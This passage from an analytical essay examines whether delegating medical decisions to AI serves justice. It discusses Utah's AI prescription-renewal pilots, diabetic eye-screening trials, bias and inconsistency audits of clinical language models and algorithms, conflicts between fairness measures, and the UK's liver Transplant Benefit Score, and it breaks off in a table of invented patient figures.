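If the machine replaces the doctors, it finds 320 more cases overall but 40 fewer among the people who already had a doctor. This loss would be greater if the machine could not reach everyone in that group. If 60 of the 400 were housebound patients without a smartphone, whom the doctors used to visit, the machine would find only 272 cases in the group, 88 fewer than the doctors did.

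A health system that can afford both doctors and AI should keep its doctors and use AI where there are none. If it can afford only one, AI finds more cases, but some patients will be worse off so that others can be better off. Those who are worse off can reasonably ask why the system could not pay for both.

### Eye screening without a specialist

The example assumes that the machine reaches more people. Two randomised trials of IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, tested something close to this assumption. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so patients need regular eye examinations. Many miss them, partly because they require another appointment with another specialist.

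*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre. The AI examined 81 of them at the centre, while the other 83 received a referral to an eye doctor and an explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others.

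The trial changed both who read the photographs and where the examination took place, so a camera in the clinic and a specialist reading the pictures elsewhere might have achieved nearly the same rate. The AI's particular advantage is that it can give a result on the spot without using a specialist's time. Screening also helps only if treatment follows, and nine of the 25 patients with an abnormal result from the AI did not go on to see an eye doctor.

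In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023), Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues measured how much specialist time the AI saved at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI for patients with diabetes or to run as usual. The clinic completed 1.59 of these patients' visits per specialist hour on the AI days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of 40%. A clinic with a long queue could use the extra capacity to see more people, or it could employ fewer specialists, in which case access would not improve. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system and is an author of both trials, so independent replication would be valuable.

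### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether AI can improve access to ordinary prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), renewals make up about 80% of medication activity, and delays lead patients to miss doses. Doctronic also noted in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and some have no provider at all.

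Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without changing the state law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. It used a regulatory sandbox, which lets officials suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the state's licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription on the agreed terms. Doctors who only lend their names to the renewals as prescribers get similar protection. Other laws stay in force, and an injured patient can still sue. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the state can end it at any time.

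Utah cannot waive federal law, which also restricts prescribing by AI. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it can approve a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also request a doctor. The software cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

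The original list contained 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. It ranged from vitamin E and melatonin, which Americans can buy without a prescription, to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal, with a free video visit for patients whose requests the AI did not clear. Doctronic's proposal listed the company's usual price for a video visit as $39.

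The pilot is cheap and convenient, but it covers only part of the access problem. It can help a patient whose doctor has retired, or who cannot get an appointment before the pills run out. Someone who has never seen a doctor, such as a person with undiagnosed high blood pressure, has no prescription to renew, and is a much clearer case of a patient whose only alternative to a machine is no care.

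The contract reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Moving from prior approval to later review crosses what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary, so the pilot's decisions are fully autonomous only from the second stage. The state later tightened the requirements for this step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the second stage.

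### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to the state's data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious, but the state considered this caution appropriate for a new system.

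Some reports give the agreement rate as 97%, a figure also from the state. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement, because only disputed cases got a second review, which could raise the rate but not lower it.

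Doctors also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is encouraging, although the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were also judging recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias could have inflated agreement. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

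We can learn little about access from these figures. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It planned to study the effects on particular groups of patients later. Without such data, we can't tell whether the typical user is a rural patient with no doctor or a busy person in Salt Lake City who would rather not phone a doctor.

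The results also come entirely from the supervised stage. In the summer of 2026, seven months into the pilot, the AI gathered information and recommended a decision, but doctors still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Utah had not yet reported results from an AI that renews prescriptions on its own. The original waiver ran until October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the state.

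### The medical board's objection

Doctors' main objection is that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, even when it looks like paperwork. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that someone must reassess the patient each time to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

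Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They declined to suspend it because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. This was a good answer in April, but it will not apply to any group of drugs that enters the second stage, because the pilot is designed to remove that safeguard.

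The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also argued that renewals often need individual judgement.

Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum. A patient who renews a blood-pressure pill from home may miss the visit at which a doctor would have noticed something else. This risk applies to people who have a doctor, like the 400 in the invented example, because people without one have no such visit to miss. The contract reduces the risk by limiting the number of renewals before the patient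 must see a clinician, in person or by video.

### Renewing a drug without the medical record

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered the board's account of how careful doctors ought to handle renewals, partly by describing how renewals often happen. The memorandum considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full record might also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

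The office compared the AI with the care people actually get. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually cannot see, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. If Doctronic had to obtain a record or arrange a video visit before every renewal, it might turn away many of the people the pilot was meant to help.

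The office therefore recommended a softer rule. On a patient's first or second visit to the platform, Doctronic would encourage them to share their record or book a free video appointment, and would ask those who declined why. This would keep the service open while showing the state why records are hard to obtain.

The comparison is fair for patients who would otherwise get a rushed approval or none at all, but the office admitted that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, while a chatbot can do neither. An up-to-date record also matters most in chronic disease.

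To limit this risk, the office relied on its choice of drugs. It wrote that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add only modest protection. Yet the same memorandum calls for blood tests for patients on two of the listed drugs, apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. For such drugs, the missing record seems more serious than the office's main argument implies.

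The office did propose extra safeguards. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and cases with any warning sign would go to a doctor. The office recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and the state has since done so. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

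### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved pilots with other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In a briefing on that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimated that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The AI must pass the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

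In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults verify their identity, give consent, answer questions and scan their face from five angles. The app then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The service costs from $4.99 a month. Utah allows it to treat only mild acne, with approved medicines that patients apply to the skin. The state permits the pilot under a waiver that lasts 12 months from the day the app becomes available, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

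All three pilots reduce the doctor's role in stages.

| Pilot | Doctors approve each case beforehand | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of common drugs | First 250 patients in the original contract; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | A random sample each month |
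| Nolla Health: first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with its physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If only the first reviewer's opinion counts, Doctronic's agreement rate is 91%, which is below both thresholds for the newer pilots. Different tasks may justify different thresholds, but a state that compares pilots should at least count agreement the same way.

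When the pilot was announced in October, two doctors still had to approve every acne prescription before it reached the patient, and this stage was to last at least four weeks. Acne is a sensible place to start because its treatments are well understood and mistakes are usually reversible. But it is a weak example of patients having to choose between AI care and no care, since people with mild acne can already buy some treatments over the counter. The pilot matters more for access as a precedent, because it can serve people who have never had a prescription.

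### Whether access requires full autonomy

A study in Kenya suggests another way to use AI where doctors are scarce. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians have less training than doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a tool that Penda developed with OpenAI. The software checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means the clinician should look again, but the clinician makes every decision.

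The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. As in the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, the researchers found no significant difference in how patients fared. The evidence that such advice improves clinicians' decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes patients healthier.

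Advice of this kind raises accuracy, but every visit still needs a clinician. In the invented district, raising the doctors' accuracy from 90% to 95% would increase the cases they find only from 360 to 380, because most people would still never see a doctor. AI advice improves access much more if it allows nurses or other health workers, who are quicker to train than doctors, to treat patients by themselves. If these workers found 85% of cases with the AI's help, they would need to reach 80% of people to match the machine's total of 680. Whether they could realistically do so depends on wages, roads and training places, and will differ between Utah and rural Kenya.

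A doctor could also approve the AI's decisions remotely, as in the first stage of Utah's pilots. If a visit takes 15 minutes and reviewing the AI's work takes three, the doctor could serve five times as many patients while still authorising every case. A 30-second review would allow 30 times as many, but hardly anyone can judge a patient's case in 30 seconds. The longer a careful review takes, the more the need for human approval limits access.

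In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. They could not examine each routine decision at that scale, so his plan needs the AI to act autonomously. A region with some doctors, reliable internet and simple cases could improve access a great deal without autonomous AI if doctors approved the AI's decisions remotely. The access argument for full autonomy is strongest where even a few minutes of a clinician's time are unavailable, or where waiting for a clinician would cause harm.

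### Doctors for the rich, machines for the poor

Critics of the access argument worry that the poor will get machines while the rich keep their doctors. Wachter calls this "economy class" medicine. The worry is partly about respect, since patients who get a chatbot while others get a person may reasonably feel that their society values them less. Critics also worry about funding. A district may have no doctor because nobody has paid for one. Once a cheap machine is available, governments and insurers may feel less pressure to pay for a doctor, and a temporary substitute could become permanent.

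Defenders of delegation can reply that medicine already has two classes, and that people in the lower one may not see a doctor at all. If a machine would find a treatable cancer, withholding it until everyone has access to a doctor does not help the patient who has that cancer now. The argument in the JAMA paper could also be extended to say that if autonomous AI becomes better than doctors, patients in "economy class" will get the more accurate diagnosis, while the rich pay extra for human contact.

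The reply succeeds as an argument against banning the machine where there is no doctor, but it depends on the assumption that the shortage of doctors can't be changed. In the invented district, adding the machine leaves nobody worse off, but using it to replace the doctors means 40 fewer diagnoses among people who used to have better care. If the patients who lose their doctors are mostly poor, the critics are right about that policy even though the total number of diagnoses rises. A more accurate machine would not fully answer their objection, because a patient may want a doctor for reasons other than accuracy.

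Governments can therefore let AI fill gaps in care while making new gaps less likely. They could require services to let patients reach a human at no extra charge, publish data on who uses the services, and track whether the number of clinicians in poor areas falls after the services arrive. Utah already requires that patients be able to reach a human. Doctronic's free video visits make its service less like "economy class" than a chatbot alone would be, as long as enough doctors are available to take the calls.

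## Justice through equal treatment of like patients

The access argument matters most where doctors are scarce, but the argument from equal treatment applies even where they are plentiful. Patients with the same illness and needs ought to get the same care, but their care may depend on which doctor is on duty, how tired that doctor is, or what the doctor assumes about people like them. If a fixed model gives like cases like answers, it could remove this unfairness, which hiring more doctors would not. Consistency is part of procedural justice, and it also affects distributive justice when the patients who get worse care tend to belong to the same groups.

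### How much doctors vary

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, offer a good test of consistency because a sample stays the same between readings. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on a worldwide course in which 751 pathologists judged what share of cells in a lung tumour carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. The course produced 4,441 pairs of readings in which the same pathologist scored the same sample on two days. With a cut-off of 1% of cells, 4.1% of results switched between positive and negative, and with a cut-off of 50%, 8.6% did. Some pathologists may have changed their answers because of what the course taught them, but a patient near the cut-off could still gain or lose a treatment depending on the day.

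Judgements vary more in harder cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They repeated their original diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but for only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells. Disagreement between pathologists can be even greater. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a systematic review, found that agreement on one precancerous change in the lining of the womb ranged from 7.1% to 98.1% across six studies.

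Random variation is unfair, like a lottery for treatment, but bias is worse because it repeatedly disadvantages the same people. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, summarise the evidence on pain, which has no objective marker, so its assessment depends heavily on a doctor's judgement. In one study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of the women received an opioid, compared with 56% of the men, and the women waited longer. In another, half of the White medical students and junior doctors believed myths about biological differences between Black and White people, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings.

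### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by giving an AI agent 16 invented cases ten times each, with nothing changed between runs, and recording six decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, two runs of the same case differed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

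The pathologists' 8.6% and the agent's 8.7% come from tasks too different for a fair comparison, but they are still a reason not to assume that a language model is more consistent than a doctor. Hospitals can make a model more consistent. Three of four models that the team ran on its own computers gave consistent answers when the researchers turned off the randomness, although a model on a company's servers remained inconsistent. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the primary model's inconsistency.

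Different models can also choose different treatments for the same patient. Young and Matthews gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same written cases about pain. For the same reference patient, a White man, one configuration chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. Some of this gap may come from differences in software and prompts, but it would still affect patients. If hospitals bought different models, a patient's treatment could depend on which supplier the hospital used rather than which doctor was on duty.

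### When cost stood in for need

Even a perfectly consistent system can be unfair. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

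The programme was meant for people with complex health needs. Because need is hard to measure, the developer had the algorithm predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The algorithm used insurance claims and left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered them for the programme.

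The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. These figures alone show little sign of bias against Black patients.

The researchers then found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. This was because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but transport, work, distrust and discrimination can keep insured people from getting care. The algorithm therefore scored people who had received too little care as if they needed little.

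Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In one sense, the algorithm did treat like patients alike, because it counted patients as alike if they were likely to cost the same. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, alongside an article by Kusner and Loftus. Kusner and Loftus point out that treating similar people similarly is hard in practice because someone must first define "similar". The scores that rank patients for donor organs also require someone to choose a definition.

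Doctors corrected little of the bias. They helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An experimental algorithm that predicted chronic illness instead of cost would have given 29.2%. In this case, a better definition of need would have improved fairness far more than the doctors' involvement did.

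### The same emergency with a different patient

Language models could also pick up bias from the human writing they learn from. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They gave each case 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

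*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as others. Patients described as Black or homeless also received more recommendations for urgent care or invasive procedures. Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes them to risk without benefit. Some differences in treatment are justified, however. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because they have nowhere to recover, but ordering a scan because a patient is rich is much harder to defend.

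Follow-up studies in 2026 have produced different results. Young and Matthews varied the race and sex of patients in their pain cases, either stating them or using a name that suggested them. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and the few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. The evidence against a difference was weaker for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. In their smaller study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered strong opioids.

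*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant effect of race or sex in OpenAI's health tool for the public. The tool gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for White patients. But the sample was small, and the true gap could have been from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

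Other tests still found unequal treatment. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked ten open models how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They then added one detail, such as the family's lack of insurance, and told the models to ignore such details. One widely used model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its answer 16% of the time. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably better. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* likewise found that GPT-4o's recommendations on real case reports shifted when researchers changed the demographic labels.

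These results may differ partly because the studies tested different tasks. Developers have good reason to train their models to be careful about race and sex, and may have given less thought to insurance or where a patient lives. Random variation may also explain some of the changes in studies that did not measure it. The evidence does not justify saying that every medical model is biased or that newer models have solved the problem. A model that shows no bias in tests on pain may still be unfair at triage. Written tests also cannot show whether a model gives less weight to a real patient's account because of how the patient speaks, which philosophers call a form of epistemic injustice.

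### Why fairness measures conflict

Even if researchers removed all bias from a model's training, they would still have to decide what counts as equal treatment, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

In an invented example, a machine screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease that affects 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In each group, the machine finds 80% of the sick people, and 80% of its alarms are correct.

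| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| Sick people the machine finds | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of healthy people who get a false alarm | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The machine looks fair to sick people, who have the same chance of having their illness detected in either group, and to people who receive an alarm, which is equally likely to be correct in both. But a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in the second.

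This follows from the numbers of sick people, whatever the machine's design. Let *p* be the share of a group that is sick, *t* the share of sick people the machine finds, and *v* the share of its alarms that are correct. The share of healthy people who get a false alarm is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the machine gives no false alarms or finds no true cases.

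The conflict became famous in criminal justice. Another article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader recounts how ProPublica journalists accused the makers of COMPAS, a score for predicting who will reoffend, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between groups. The company replied that the score was equally reliable for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, showed that a score can meet both standards only in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or when the predicted outcome is equally common in both groups.

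Someone therefore has to choose. A hospital could reduce false alarms in the first group by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose this cut false alarms from 100 to 25, or 5% of healthy people, but also cut the number of sick people found from 400 to 300. Healthy people in both groups would now face the same risk of a false alarm, but 100 more cases would be missed in the first group, which is the sicker one. The stricter standard would be a bad choice if a false alarm meant only a second blood test and a missed case could be fatal. It might be a good choice if a false alarm led to risky surgery for a disease that usually progresses slowly.

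The conflict applies to doctors too, because the arithmetic is the same for them. But a doctor's threshold is usually implicit and may vary from patient to patient, while a machine needs an explicit one that others can inspect. The machine's developer should not choose the threshold alone, because the developer does not suffer from either kind of error. A doctor seeing one patient at a time can't settle it either, because the pattern only appears across many patients. A public health authority is better placed to choose, as long as patients from the affected groups take part and it publishes its reasons. Kusner and Loftus similarly suggest a rotating panel from different fields to investigate how algorithms affect the people concerned.

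### One blind spot for every patient

A health system could avoid the differences between models by using one model everywhere. But any mistake the model made would then affect every patient with the same kind of case.

In one case tested by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a patient with worsening asthma needed to go to the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health advised this in only 4 of 32 responses. The others recommended less urgent care, even though the tool's explanations could identify a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble. If the tool behaved the same way with real patients, asking it again would usually produce the same bad advice.

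The value of a second opinion depends on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the first. Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 sick patients, and a doctor who misses 20% of cases, independently of the AI, then examines all 1,000. Together they would miss only 20 patients. A second copy of the AI would miss half as many patients as the doctor, but if it has the same blind spots as the first copy, it would miss the same 100 patients. A different AI that shares half of those blind spots would still miss at least 50 of them. In this example, the doctor gives the best second opinion despite being the least accurate of the three.

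In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions to test whether different models make different mistakes. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying for hospitals that hope to check one leading model with another, although the study used exam questions rather than real patient cases.

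The team also simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, but the same pattern in medicine could leave a patient unable to get a referral from any clinic in the region.

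*Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)* summarises earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on why this can happen. Each institution may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, yet society can be worse off than with less precise but independent judges.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* gives a reason for caution about such findings. The measured similarity between models depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models, and it can nearly vanish under a different assumption. For example, two independent models may well give the same wrong answer to a question that misleads almost everyone. Doctors are not fully independent either. They read many of the same textbooks, and the medical students with false beliefs about race suggest that a bias can be widespread without shared software. Automation bias can add to the overlap by leading doctors to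 defer to the AI, so a human second opinion is most valuable when the doctor reaches it independently.

### Auditing and correcting a model

Defenders of delegation can reply that shared errors are easier to find and fix. A researcher who suspects that a doctor treats a woman differently than he would a man can't send the same patient back as a man. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that researchers can do almost exactly this with a language model by changing one word in the case. Such audits can also be cheap. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for the commercial model responses in their study.

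Correcting an algorithm can also work. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried having the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Retraining millions of doctors to remove a bias of that size would take far longer and might not succeed.

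Correction has also reduced bias in language models, though less completely. After Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases, the share of its answers that changed with irrelevant details fell from 16% to 5%. Nurses had assigned the urgency levels in many of those cases, so the trained model could still have learned biases from them that this test would miss. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, changing the instructions to GPT-4o reduced bias in 67% of cases in the Nature Medicine study.

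The reply is therefore persuasive, but it depends on somebody who will carry out the audits and has the power to act on them. Obermeyer's team had unusual access to the algorithm's data, which companies generally keep private. Auditors also have to know what to look for. Testing for the effects of race and sex would not have revealed the models' sensitivity to insurance, and testing cost predictions had revealed nothing wrong with the algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a small real bias can easily be missed amid a model's random variation. Auditors must run a particular case several times to learn whether bias affected it, although one run per case can be enough to test for an overall bias against a group across many cases.

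Each new version of a model needs another audit, because an update that fixes one bias may introduce another. Since developers can correct all copies of a model together, a bad correction can reach every patient at once. Developers can limit this danger by trying each update in a few clinics first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

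## Justice in sharing out scarce organs, beds and funds

A donor liver given to one patient is unavailable to everyone else who needs one, whereas a hospital can give the same antibiotic to every patient with the same infection. On 1 April 2023, 815 people were on the UK's waiting list for a liver, and another 1,148 joined over the next twelve months. Someone has to rank these patients, which makes allocation the most direct test of justice across a whole society. The case for delegating such decisions to AI rests partly on the premise that explicit rules rank patients more fairly than case-by-case human judgement.

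### Need, benefit, youth or luck

Suppose one liver is suitable for two patients, aged 30 and 65, and the older one will probably die sooner without it. Under a rule of need, the 65-year-old gets the liver. Under a rule of total benefit, it goes to whoever would gain the most years of life, which is the 30-year-old if the gain is counted over a whole lifetime. A youngest-first rule also gives it to the 30-year-old, but because she has lived fewer years, regardless of how many the transplant would add. A lottery gives both patients an equal chance.

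All four rules have awkward results. Giving priority to the patients in greatest need can mean giving a liver to someone too ill to live long with it, and maximising total benefit can mean passing over a dying patient for one who could have waited. Under a youngest-first rule, people's claims weaken as they age. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance but ignores facts that most people think matter.

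Most countries have leaned towards allocating organs by need, partly because need is much easier to predict than survival after a transplant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that Australia and many others therefore rely on versions of the MELD score, a simple formula for how urgently a patient needs a transplant.

Intensive care beds raise a further problem because a hospital can take a bed back, which it can't do with a transplanted liver. The rule therefore has to cover whether doctors may move a patient out of a bed when someone who would benefit more arrives.

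### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The UK became an exception in March 2018, when it began ranking patients waiting for a liver by predicted benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the scheme offers livers to named patients mainly when the donor is brain-dead. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are still offered to transplant centres instead.

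When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the adults on the national list whose blood group and weight are compatible. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with that donor's liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score differs from one liver to the next. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient declines, the offer passes to the next.

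In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a scheme with no physician override and no appeals process. Doctors could turn down a liver they considered unsuitable for their patient, but they could not move a patient up the list. The ranking was therefore fully autonomous, although surgeons still decided whether to operate.

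Before the scheme was adopted, researchers simulated allocation by need, by success after transplant and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. A paper by the scheme's developers, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the list fell in the first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than its predecessor, but suspect that some of the gain came from replacing regional lists with a national one.

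### Five years or a lifetime

The score ignores anything that happens after five years. Let *T*₁ be how long a patient would live with the transplant, *T*₀ how long without it, and *H* the horizon, the number of years that count. The average gain that the score measures is then

E[min(*T*₁, *H*)] − E[min(*T*₀, *H*)]

where E means the average over possible outcomes, and "min" cuts off every year beyond the horizon. For the two invented patients, the figures might look like this.

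| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| In the next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| **Gain over five years** | **1.1** | **2.5** |
| In total, without a transplant | 6.0 | 2.4 |
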